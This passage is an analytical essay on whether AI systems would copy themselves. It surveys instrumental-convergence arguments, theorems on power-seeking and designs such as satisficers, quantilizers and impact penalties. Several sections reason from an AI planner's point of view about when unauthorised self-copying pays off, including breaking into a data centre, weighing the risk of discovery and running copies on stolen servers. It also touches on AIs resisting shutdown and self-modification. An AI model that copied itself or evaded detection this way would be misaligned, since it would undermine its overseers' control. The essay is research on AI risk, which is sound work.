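He argues that expansion this easy would suit almost any goal, even one that seems to give an AI no reason to leave its planet. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its own planet could use material from other solar systems to build defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways to run it. Each extra solar system would help less than the last, but getting more resources would also keep getting easier, so it might never be better for the AI to stop. He makes a similar argument about an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips, as long as endlessly checking that it has succeeded has no downside for it.

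This argument is mainly about a singleton, a single decision-making power with no serious rivals. It is weaker if expansion takes a lot of resources or if rivals expanded first. If an AI isn't sure whether it has powerful rivals, Bostrom thinks strategic considerations could change the conclusion in ways nobody fully understands.

Even a singleton could have reasons not to develop an otherwise useful technology. Bostrom's list includes having no use for it, needing too many resources to develop it, discounting the future too steeply to invest, having a terminal goal that forbids it, and having made a binding promise not to develop it. A singleton unsure of staying united might also avoid anything that could help parts of it rebel, such as a fleet of probes that might become disloyal.

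The probes also don't have to be copies of the AI that launches them. A probe could carry a simple program that builds more probes and sends only energy or data home. Such a program would be a proxy agent, even though it copied itself. But a message to a probe 50 light years away takes 50 years to arrive, so the AI can't make the probe's decisions for it. The more the probe has to decide, the more useful it is for the system on board to share the AI's goal and most of its abilities. Bostrom's argument supports self-reproducing machines more strongly than it supports an AI copying itself.

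### What follows for goals in general

Omohundro and Bostrom want to predict what AIs will do even when nobody knows their goals. This requires a claim about goals in general, and several philosophers and mathematicians have tried to state and prove one. To apply Tarsney's version to copying, we would have to ask whether an agent with randomly generated goals would be likely to copy itself. Answering that would require specifying everything the agent could do later with and without copies.

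*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves some results about resources in a model where the universe consists of separate regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. At every step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and its options there depend on the resources it assigns to that region. Regions affect each other only through the agent's supply of resources. The agent picks the plan that gives the highest utility.

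A region that the agent doesn't care about might contain a *cheap lunch*, which is a plan that produces resources and replaces any it uses, such as building solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent could carry out a cheap lunch using only resources that its best plan leaves idle, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans take resources from the region. This still holds if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the region's final state could matter to it.

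They illustrate this with a toy world made of bits. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip another bit. Suppose it wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, which has four bits, all set to 0. If it uses only the home region, it can burn two bits to flip the other two, ending with two 1s. If it can also burn four bits in a neighbouring region, it can flip all four at home. It will therefore burn the neighbouring bits unless it cares about them enough to give up the two extra 1s.

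These results don't directly apply to copying, because the agent in the model stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes even self-preservation awkward to analyze. They could model death by having the agent lose all its useful actions when certain regions enter certain states, but they call such fixes ad hoc. The setup also removes the main reason to want copies as extra workers, because the agent can already act in every region at once.

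We could bring copying into the model by treating a copy's work as a resource. Suppose an AI rents a server, runs a copy on it, and the copy earns more than the rent. In the model, this is a cheap lunch, and if the profit lets the AI do something valuable that it otherwise couldn't, all its best plans will use the server somehow. But if an ordinary program would earn just as much, the AI could run that instead of a copy. A copy also doesn't fit Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumption that extra resources never hurt because an agent can always leave them unused. A running copy can act on its own, so the AI may not be able to ignore it.

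Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion in *Instrumental Divergence* by letting the agent care about much more. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and scores every complete way the world could turn out, including what Sia herself does. We start with no reason to expect one world to score higher than another. High and low scores are equally likely, and knowing one world's score doesn't help us predict any other's.

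In a single choice between two options, random desires of this kind are equally likely to favor either one. If Sia's only choice is whether to copy herself, there is a 50% chance that she prefers to, however much copying would improve her chances of finishing a catalogue. The world where she makes a copy and finishes the catalogue has a different random score from the world where she finishes it alone, so she may strongly prefer one to the other.

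With three or more options, Sia is a little more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow proved this for scores drawn from the same bell curve. How widely the expected utility of an option tends to vary then depends on how its probability is spread over different worlds:

spread ∝ √Σ P(world)²

An option that is certain to produce one particular world has the widest spread of possible scores. A wider spread makes both very high and very low scores more likely, so this option is the most likely to be Sia's favorite and also the most likely to be her least favorite.

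Suppose an AI can work alone with a 60% chance of success, add a copy and raise the chance to 84%, or hand the job to a contractor who succeeds half the time. For simplicity, assume each option leads to only two worlds, success and failure. The spreads are about 0.72 for working alone, 0.86 for copying and 0.71 for using the contractor. An AI with randomly drawn desires would copy itself about 35% of the time, work alone 33% of the time and use the contractor 32% of the time. This bias towards copying is tiny and could disappear in practice, because an AI may find it hard to predict what its copies will do or how people will react if they discover them. Gallow makes a similar point about an AI that improves its own mind, since it can't know in advance what its improved self will choose.

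Gallow found two other biases. One is towards options that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she ranks the prizes at random, the first will be her favorite only one time in five, so she will wait on the first day 80% of the time. This bias gives her some reason to make a copy that she can delete later, and to put off releasing one that she could never recall. It doesn't give her a general reason to protect herself. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can choose certain safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Random desires make her more likely to play, because surviving leads to more choices.

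The other bias is towards keeping her own desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep her current desires, which would let her pick either of two prizes later, or adopt new ones that would make her take the first prize. Two of the three possible results come from keeping her desires, so if all three scores come from the same bell curve, she keeps them two-thirds of the time. The same arithmetic applies to copies. If Sia has already decided to send a copy to make the choice for her, and only has to decide whether to change its desires first, she will send an exact copy two-thirds of the time. This makes her more likely to want exact copies than altered ones, but it doesn't make her more likely to want copies in the first place.

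The two analyses differ mainly in what an agent can care about. The agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe judges a plan only by its final result, while Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about the method just as much. Gallow's probabilities are a poor guide to an AI that we know wants a finished catalogue, because such an AI values a finished catalogue about as much whether or not it made copies to help. He accepts that it is reasonable to think training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this aside to test the case where we know nothing about an AI's desires.

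Training can also lead an AI to care about how it reaches its goals, for example by making it dislike acting without permission. Whether such an AI copies itself depends on how strong the dislike is, which we can't determine from either set of theorems.

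## When a planner would rather not have copies

An AI that has an ambitious goal and doesn't mind breaking rules may still decide not to copy itself. A copy can act on its own, and its actions or people's reaction to it could ruin the project it was supposed to protect.

The earlier backup calculation gave each instance a 60% chance of surviving and charged a small fixed cost for every extra copy. Suppose instead that copies are free, but that each one adds an independent probability *h* of losing everything. With *n* instances, the chance of success is

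P(success) = (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − 0.4ⁿ)

| Instances | h = 0 | h = 0.05 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.798 | 0.756 | 0.672 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 0.845 | 0.758 | 0.599 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 0.974 | 0.835 | 0.710 | 0.499 | 0.334 |

When *h* is 0.1, two or three instances are about equally good. When *h* is 0.2, the planner does best with two, and when *h* is above about 0.29, it does best alone.

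More generally, if one instance survives with probability *p*, a first copy is worth making only when

h < (1 − p) / (2 − p)

Other things being equal, an AI that is likely to fail alone is more likely to risk copying itself than one that is likely to succeed. An AI with a 95% chance of succeeding alone should refuse a copy that adds more than about 5% danger, and one with a 99% chance should refuse anything above 1%. An AI that will almost certainly fail alone can accept a danger of nearly 50%, because it has little to lose.

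### Provoking a response

Making an unauthorised copy is dangerous partly because the people in charge may cancel the whole project if they find it. *The Veto Variable* treats people's power to override an AI as a disadvantage that the AI has to take into account whatever its goal is, even if it has nothing against people. The argument is a warning about AIs that resist shutdown, but the same power also gives an AI a reason to avoid actions that would make people want to shut it down.

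This danger may come mostly from the first copy. If the AI has to break into a data centre to make that copy, the break-in might carry a 30% risk of discovery, while further copies inside add almost none. Two instances would then succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.588, slightly worse than working alone. Three would succeed with probability 0.655 and four with probability 0.682. The planner should therefore make several copies or none. If the risk of discovery were above 40%, no number of copies would improve its chance of success.

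### Copies that stop sharing the goal

Omohundro remarks that systems with many copies will still usually want to preserve themselves, because each will be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of the others'. He gives this as a reason for an AI not to treat itself as expendable, but the same uncertainty also makes copying less attractive.

How much the risk of goal drift reduces a copy's value depends on what the copy does after its goal has drifted. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a copy drifts and stops helping with the project. The copy then survives and keeps its goal with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the chance of success with two instances falls from 0.84 to 0.816. If a copy that drifts will instead wreck the project, the chance of success falls to 0.756. A planner can therefore tolerate some copies that might stop helping, but it has to be much more careful about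 copies that might work against it.

An exact copy starts out as committed to the goal as the original. The original has more reason to doubt the copy later, when the two have had different experiences and the original can no longer check what the copy is doing. Distance makes checking harder, so dispersing copies, which Omohundro recommends as protection against fires and power cuts, also makes it harder to notice if a copy's goal drifts. But the original's own goal might drift too, and a nearby copy could help it notice.

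A copy might also change its goal deliberately. Omohundro describes a system so poor that it accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a criminal system that agrees to value obeying the law to stay out of prison. A chess robot's copy that could no longer pay for its server might make a similar bargain. The original might approve, since a copy that plays chess half the time is better than no copy, but it should expect less from copies that are likely to need such a bargain.

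### Does an AI have an alignment problem of its own?

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, predicts that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would have the same reasons to fear a smarter successor as people have to fear smarter AI.

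Suppose a paperclip-making AI builds a more capable system to collect steel. The new system might take apart the hardware its maker runs on, and its maker might be unable to stop it. Giving the new system the same official objective, making paperclips, would not solve the problem, because an AI may learn to value something that merely accompanied the results it was rewarded for in training. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. In an experiment that Salib cites, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, always with more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

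An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure. The first AI could not simply write its real goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that it may understand no better than its developers do. It also could not count on changing the successor back. Salib expects a successor with new goals to want to keep them.

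Whether an AI acts on this worry depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and giving an improved version its own goals. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, since most people can follow the argument, and to learn how to pass on their goals last. An AI of roughly human ability would then put off improving itself until it had solved the alignment problem. He concedes that people might make AIs more capable anyway.

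Most of this argument does not apply to exact copies. Copying involves no new training, so the copy has whatever goals the original has, even if neither of them can work out what those goals are. One copy is also no more capable than the original, so it has no obvious advantage if they come into conflict. And self-improvement takes advanced knowledge of machine learning, while copying takes little more than access to the right files and a suitable machine, so an AI might be able to copy itself before it could see any danger in doing so.

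Salib gives two reasons why an AI might hesitate to make millions of exact copies of itself. Large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways their members do not want. He also suggests that millions of human-level AIs could together amount to a superintelligence if people let them coordinate freely. The original might then face something more capable than itself after all. This is a good reason not to make a million copies, but a weak reason for the archive AI not to make a single copy on a second server.

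### Rivals from the start

Salib's second reason is that the AI's goal may be indexical, meaning that it refers to the AI itself. If an AI wants to be the one that bends as much metal as possible, its copy would compete with it for wire. He thinks goals like this are likely to be the default, because developers usually have to reward an AI for what it does itself. Rewarding it whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would teach it almost nothing.

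That is true of the reward, but it does not determine what the AI learns to want. If nothing else in the training environment makes paperclips, an AI that wants more paperclips and an AI that wants to make more paperclips itself will get exactly the same reward, even though only the first would welcome a copy. Salib's own argument about misgeneralization should make us unsure which of the two goals training would produce.

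A self-interested AI could try to avoid the rivalry by committing to some way of sharing before it makes the copy. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that this is possible only when the copying is intentional, as it is for a planner. But the commitment has to bind both instances afterwards, and each will be tempted to break it if it can. They might cooperate without any commitment if each reasoned that the other would make the same choice. Brcic and Yampolskiy are sceptical, because this assumes a simple situation and identical conditions for both. They point out that human minds are quite similar, yet people do not manage to cooperate this way.

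Even copies that share a goal can slow each other down. If the archive AI starts a copy on the server it is already using, the two share that server's computing power and probably get no more done than one would. The copy also provides no protection, because a single server failure stops both.

### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Drift counts against copying only if the planner cares what happens to its present goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual argument that it must care. If an agent is devoted to maximising a utility function and can predict that an action would change that function, it will never choose that action, because it would then stop maximising its current function.

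Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to your ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing your ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality, because by the time it fails to take the means to that goal, it no longer has the goal.

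In one example from the online discussion of the paper, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She missed no cake on Monday, when she still had the goal, and by Tuesday she no longer had it. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and claims only that giving it up isn't irrational. Southan doesn't predict that AIs will give up their goals.

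A similar puzzle arises in the philosophy of rationality. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, in its *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, discusses a view on which people who have an end but do not intend the means they believe necessary can become consistent by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means are necessary. One objection is that these options do not all seem equally rational.

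A critic of the timing argument uses the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing to do what getting one requires. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and answer that an agent that still has a goal can't have failed to achieve it by abandoning it, since that failure always comes afterwards. The critic responds that Marian is irrational because she refuses the necessary means, regardless of when the failure happens.

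Another commenter explains the disagreement with two ways of adding up the value of future states. An agent can judge every state *s* by the values it has now, V₀, or judge each state by the values it will have at that time, Vₜ:

Judging by present values: E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]

Judging by future values: E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

An agent that judges by its present values has a reason to protect them, while one that judges by its future values would want to switch at once to a goal that is very easy to achieve. Southan finds it plausible that AIs will judge by their present values, but replies that this is an extra assumption about AIs, and that the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to cover even very alien minds. That seems right, but the assumption is already part of the expected-utility model, in which a planner scores all its options with the utility function it has when it chooses. The critic's conclusion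 about Marian therefore holds for an AI that fits the model.

The timing problem also applies less to copies. When Ronya abandons her goal, she no longer wants the cake she turns down. But suppose Marian sends an exact duplicate of herself to paint the wall, knowing that the duplicate will probably come to prefer red. On the second day the wall is red and the original Marian still wants it blue, so she has failed to achieve a goal she never gave up. An AI that expects its copies to drift can be in the same position, so it has a reason to avoid making them even if Southan and colleagues are right. Their argument matters more for an AI that changes its own goals, or that shuts down and leaves everything to a successor.

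### Safer ways to get the same help

A stored backup can protect a goal without creating a second agent. While switched off, it uses no processing time, has no experiences that might change its goals, and can't compete with the original. Suppose the backup adds no danger, and there is a 50% chance that someone restarts it if the original fails. Once restarted, it has the usual 60% chance of finishing the job. The overall chance of success is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.72, which is better than running any number of copies if each copy adds more than about 14% danger.

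A proxy agent can also be safer than a copy, as long as it is simple. The program that reads old handwriting for the archive AI will not try to take the archive AI's server for itself. Capable proxies don't offer the same safety, as the steel-collecting system showed. Salib also describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which an AI can improve itself only by creating narrower models that specialise in gaining power, and has no way to align them. Such an AI might reasonably decide not to build them. If it needed help with a task that no simple program could do, an exact copy would probably be less dangerous than a specialist in gaining power.

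### Restraint without rivals

The reasons Bostrom lists for a singleton to leave a technology undeveloped, mentioned earlier with space probes, also apply to an AI deciding whether to copy itself. For example, a binding promise not to make copies would still hold if copying later became convenient.

His point about stability applies especially well to copies. He suggests that a world government unsure of staying in power might avoid technologies that would help rebels and weapons that would make its collapse more destructive. Copies could have both effects. If a singleton put a thousand instances of itself in charge of different regions, any of them might rebel if its goals drifted, and if the singleton broke up, there could be a thousand equally capable sides. It could avoid this by keeping one central system and using simpler machines elsewhere.

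A singleton also has less need to hurry. Bostrom notes that some of today's reasons for developing technology, such as arms races, would not apply to it. By contrast, an AI with rivals may make copies it doesn't fully trust because its rivals would otherwise take the hardware.

### Who owns the copy

For an AI that works for pay, the value of a copy also depends on who owns it and who is responsible for its debts. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated the same act of copying under three sets of rules. Sixteen AI route planners and sixteen exact copies of them served eight customers, who posted 64 paid tasks. All the tasks competed for only four computing slots.

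Under the first set of rules, each copy was a new independent supplier that took on tasks and kept its own earnings. Under the second, copying meant that the original planner licensed out its skill without creating a new supplier. A temporary worker with no account did each task and then disappeared, and the original received the payment. Under the third, each copy was a successor that inherited the original's standing commitment but none of its money. The original and its successors shared one duty to do each task, and whichever did the task received the payment and released the others from the duty.

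The planners found the same routes in the same time under all three sets of rules, but there were 40 economic participants, including customers, under the first and third sets and 24 under the second.

The simulation was not designed to test incentives, but we can work out how its rules might affect them. Suppose an AI cares only about the credits in its own account. It pays 30 credits to run a copy, and the copy's work earns 100. If the copy is an independent supplier, the original loses 30 credits and gains a competitor. If the original licenses its skill, it makes a profit of 70. If the copy is a successor, it keeps the 100, so the original benefits only if the copy's work saves it from a penalty of more than 30 credits for an unfinished task. An AI that just wants the tasks done would value the copy equally in all three cases, as long as it could afford to run it.

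Shared debts and duties could also affect whether a planner copies itself. Every task in the simulation succeeded and the original planners started with empty accounts, so nobody had to answer for a copy's failure. If an AI shared its copy's duties, it might be responsible for a task that the copy had accepted and then abandoned, which would be a reason to make fewer copies or supervise them more closely. These rules would be hard to enforce against copies running secretly on stolen servers, but an AI that could profit from a licensed copy would have less reason to risk making a secret one.

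## Satisficing and bounded goals

An AI that seems to want very little may still have a use for copies of itself. Such an AI could have any of three designs. An AI with a *limited target* wants something finite, such as 32 paperclips. An AI with a *bounded utility function* may always want more, but its utility can't rise above a ceiling. A *satisficer* accepts any option it expects to be good enough and doesn't look for the best one. An AI with either of the first two designs can still be a maximiser, and a maximiser will do a great deal of work for a tiny improvement.

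Suppose an AI can make nine paperclips for certain on its own machine, or try to spread copies of itself across the internet, with a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million paperclips and otherwise none. The gamble yields ten paperclips on average, so an AI that values every paperclip equally takes it. An AI whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips expects almost no utility from the gamble, so it makes the nine itself. A satisficer that requires an average of at least nine could choose either, because both meet its goal. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post by Armstrong, uses a more extreme gamble to make the same distinction.

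### Limited targets and endless checking

Bostrom describes an AI that maximises its chance of having made 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It can then check again in case it made a mistake the first time. Each round of tests helps much less than the one before, but the AI will continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

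The AI could make copies of itself to do the checking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the batch, and each copy that inspects it finds and fixes 90% of the remaining errors. The first inspector raises the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, the second to 0.9999 and the third to 0.99999. The chance never reaches 1, so if making a copy has no downside, the AI always has a reason to make another. The same is true of backups. With the 60% survival rate from the earlier example, a tenth instance would still add about 0.00016 to the chance of success.

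A very small penalty for each inspector is enough to stop this. With a penalty of a millionth of a unit of utility, the AI makes four inspectors, and with a billionth it makes seven. But the penalty has to affect something the AI cares about. An AI that cares only about its 32 paperclips has no other use for electricity or servers, so a large bill would not deter it unless someone might see the bill and cut off the power. A risk to the paperclips would deter it. If making the first inspector carried a 1% risk of losing the whole batch, the chance of success would fall from 0.99 to about 0.989, and the AI would not make any inspectors.

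A bounded utility function can also make an AI more cautious as it gets closer to the ceiling. Suppose an AI's utility from *n* paperclips is

U = n / (n + 1)

Suppose an AI values n paperclips at n/(n + 1), so nine are worth 0.9 and 99 are worth 0.99. Copying itself would double its total but carries a 1% risk of losing everything. With nine paperclips, copying has an expected value of 0.99 × 18/19 = 0.938, which is more than 0.9, so the AI makes the copy. With 99, the expected value is 0.99 × 198/199 = 0.985, which is less than 0.99, so it does not. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would accept a risk of up to 50% to double its total, however many paperclips it already had. The bounded AI would still make copies to protect its 99 paperclips if something threatened them and the copies were safe enough.

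### Accepting anything good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people and animals choose without finding the best option. In the backup example, one instance finishes the job with probability 0.6, two with probability 0.84 and three with probability 0.936. A satisficer that requires a probability of at least 0.8 therefore has to make one copy but doesn't need a second. One that requires 0.99 needs six instances.

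A satisficer with a threshold of only 0.5 can meet it by working alone. If copying takes no resources and is safe, running a hundred instances also meets the threshold, so the goal allows copying without favoring it.

Two satisficers with the same goal and threshold can then behave very differently, depending on how they choose among acceptable options. A satisficer that takes the first option it finds will probably work alone, because a search is likely to reach simple plans before complicated ones. One that prefers the plan using the fewest servers will work alone. One that picks a number of instances at random from 1 to 100 will make at least one copy 99% of the time and will run about 50 instances on average. One that breaks ties by taking the plan most likely to succeed will run all 100 instances, as a maximiser would.

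There may also be no acceptable option. If a single event has a 0.5 probability of destroying every instance, no number of copies can raise the probability of success to 0.8, and the threshold doesn't determine what the AI should do. A designer could have it do nothing or get as close to the threshold as it can. The second design would make it behave like a maximiser in the situations where its chances were worst.

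Making a satisficer care about staying satisfied is also difficult. A commenter on Armstrong's post considers an AI that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold. Once it reached the threshold, such an AI could blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its expected utility.

### Whether satisficers become maximisers

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to change its own code has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. In general,

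E(U(an agent maximises U)) ≥ E(U(an agent satisfices U))

Armstrong argues that a satisficer can do better by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Even if the satisficer has a complicated plan that is good enough, it could instead become a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self. Armstrong allows an exception where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers. He concludes that we should assume satisficers are about as likely as maximisers to be dangerous, unless they have very well-designed rules against such changes.

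In the backup example, an AI that requires a success rate of 0.8 could stop at two instances. If it turned itself into a maximiser and copying had no downside, it would keep making copies.

The inequality only shows that becoming a maximiser is at least as good as remaining a satisficer. A satisficer that already has a good enough option doesn't need a better one, so it has no reason to change. A commenter, BruceyB, answers this with an example in which the change is necessary. Sally is a satisficer on a game show, and she requires an average of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can turn them down to get ten. As a satisficer, she knows she will take the nine, so her average is only 8.5. A maximiser would take the ten and average nine. Sally can meet her requirement only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

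Sally's difficulty comes from making one decision at a time. If she could choose a complete strategy before the game and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite herself. Armstrong infers that a satisficer that commits to a strategy in this way already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. Another commenter notes that it could still use its own rule to choose among strategies that are good enough.

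Others objected that Armstrong had left the satisficing threshold out of the utility function. An AI whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips gains nothing by wanting more. An AI that gets utility only when the expected number is between 8 and 11 would strictly prefer not to become an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would soon make too many. Armstrong replied that these agents were already maximisers with bounded utility functions, and the two sides agreed that they were mostly arguing about words. His original argument is more convincing as a warning to designers than as a prediction, because a threshold usually gives an AI no reason to turn itself into an agent without one, though it doesn't prevent this.

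### Counting goals that favor copying

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives another reason to doubt that satisficing makes an AI safe. Turner and other colleagues had earlier proved that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to stay alive and keep its options open. The 2022 paper extends this result to agents that don't optimise.

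In its simplest example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. A maximiser goes right in the four where a fruit has the highest utility. A satisficer that picks at random among the endings worth at least 3 always goes right when death is worth 0, and goes right half the time in the other four cases. Averaged over all six, it goes right two-thirds of the time, the same as the maximiser.

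Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing a setting, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose one set of outcomes contains *n* relabelled versions of a smaller set. They prove that, for many such rules, at least *n* times as many reshuffled versions of a utility function make the rule favor the larger set as make it favor the smaller one. They call the relabelled versions "copies", meaning copies of a set of outcomes, not of an AI. The result covers maximisers, satisficers, agents that choose the worst option, and any other rule that considers only the expected utility of each option.

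The theorem applies to an AI copying itself only if copying gives the AI access to more outcomes. If it can reach one final outcome by working alone and ten others with the help of copies, at least ten times as many reshuffled goals favor copying as favor working alone.

The outcomes must also match after relabelling, which is a demanding condition when copying is risky. Suppose working alone leads to outcome A for certain, while copying gives the AI a choice of two gambles. One has a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of C, and the other reverses those chances. Copying offers more options, but neither gamble is a relabelled version of a certain outcome. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0, a maximiser does best by working alone in four of the six ways to assign those values.

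The AI must be competent enough for a change of goal to change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps and treasure. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no reward for anything outside that room could lead it there. Similarly, no change of goal will make an AI copy itself if it can't work out how. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because a useful method must be able to train an AI for many tasks.

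The theorem also counts every reshuffled goal equally, although developers don't choose goals by shuffling. Thorstad criticizes the earlier theorem for this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those values, 18 would make a crime his favorite option. This doesn't mean that he narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and his ability to learn made some values much more likely than others. He expects the same of an intelligent AI with reasonably good training.

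The result can also depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an AI counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most goals would now favor going to Dreamland. If we reply that an intelligent AI wouldn't care which sheep it was counting, we have abandoned the counting argument that was supposed to show it would avoid shutdown. The same applies to copying. An AI working alone could catalogue ten boxes in more than three million different orders. If we count each order as a separate outcome and lump all the copying plans together, most goals will favor working alone.

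Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved anyone will build an AI that seeks power. But their theorem shows that changing the decision rule from "take the best" to "take anything good enough" isn't a general solution. If most acceptable plans involve copies, a satisficer that picks among them at random will probably copy itself.

### Sampling from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a design meant to keep unusual plans rare (summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015). It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, weighted by how likely the person would be to choose them. It ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent.

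Imagine a million ordinary plans, all equally likely, of which exactly one involves the AI secretly copying itself. A maximiser will choose that plan if it is the best. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% chooses at random from the best 10,000 plans, so it picks the copying plan with a probability of one in 10,000 if the plan is among them and never picks it otherwise. More generally, if *q* is the fraction of plans it samples from,

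P(plan) ≤ P_ordinary(plan) / q

With the top 1%, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was before, and with the top 10%, the limit is ten times. Average harm can increase by at most the same factor. If ordinary plans cause $10 of accidental damage on average, a top-1% quantilizer will cause at most $1,000 on average, even if its designers never thought to measure that kind of damage. Taylor showed that no other strategy with this limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

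The guarantee depends on how rare copying is in the distribution of ordinary plans. Companies routinely start extra instances of their AI systems to handle more work. If one ordinary plan in 50 does this and those plans work best, every plan in the top 1% could involve copying, so the quantilizer would always copy itself. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers quantilizers that start with every plan equally likely, because strange plans are then as likely as ordinary ones.

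MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. A one-in-10,000 chance of copying per decision becomes a 63% chance of copying at least once over 10,000 independent decisions. Someone who chose ordinary plans without ranking them would have about a 1% chance over the same number of decisions. Quantilizers also give little protection when ordinary plans tend to have either very good or very bad results, because they can multiply the harm of an already dangerous starting point by 100. *Quantilization*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build.

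### Impact penalties and aspirations

Designers could also add an impact penalty, which lowers the AI's utility for each change it makes to the world beyond its task. If the AI in the backup example loses 0.25 utility for each copy it makes, it will work alone, because the first copy raises its chance of success by only 0.24.

A penalty for copying may not stop an AI whose goal has no limit. Suppose the archive AI wants as many catalogue entries as possible, and the penalty for each copy is worth 1,000 entries. A copy that adds 90 entries a day makes up for its penalty in less than two weeks. *Instrumental convergence*, another LessWrong article, claims that most agents seek resources, but makes an exception for agents that have both a low-impact design and goals they can achieve with limited effort. Such an agent would probably take only the resources its task required. Building one would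 take deliberate work, and if that work failed, the AI would probably go back to seeking resources.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) instead describes agents that receive a range of acceptable results, called an *aspiration set*, and try to make their expected total fall inside it. They use separate criteria for performance and safety to choose among the ways of doing this. If we ask for a success rate between 0.6 and 0.9 in the backup example, the AI can run one instance or two, but three would succeed too often. A safety criterion that prefers fewer copies then makes it run only one. A satisficer could do the same with the right tie-breaking rule, but here the rule is part of the design.

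These agents can follow several measures at once without combining them into a single score. The archive AI's aspiration might be to write between 90 and 110 entries a day while using no more than 1.1 servers on average. It couldn't then make up for extra servers by writing more entries, as an AI with a simple impact penalty could. But a limit on the average still allows rare extremes, since a plan that uses one server 99% of the time and eleven servers 1% of the time also averages 1.1. An upper limit on results doesn't limit copies either, because a hundred copies could each work very slowly. Whether the AI makes those copies depends on what the safety criteria measure.

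### A limited AI with an unlimited proxy

An AI that never copies itself can still build something that does. Two commenters on Armstrong's post describe how a satisficer might do this. One thinks that building a maximising assistant to gather resources will fairly often be a simple and effective way to reach a threshold, and that the assistant may carry on unsupervised after the threshold is reached. The other suggests that an AI that can't modify its own code could instead build a maximiser, or a self-reproducing paperclip machine that is far from being a maximiser but still extremely dangerous.

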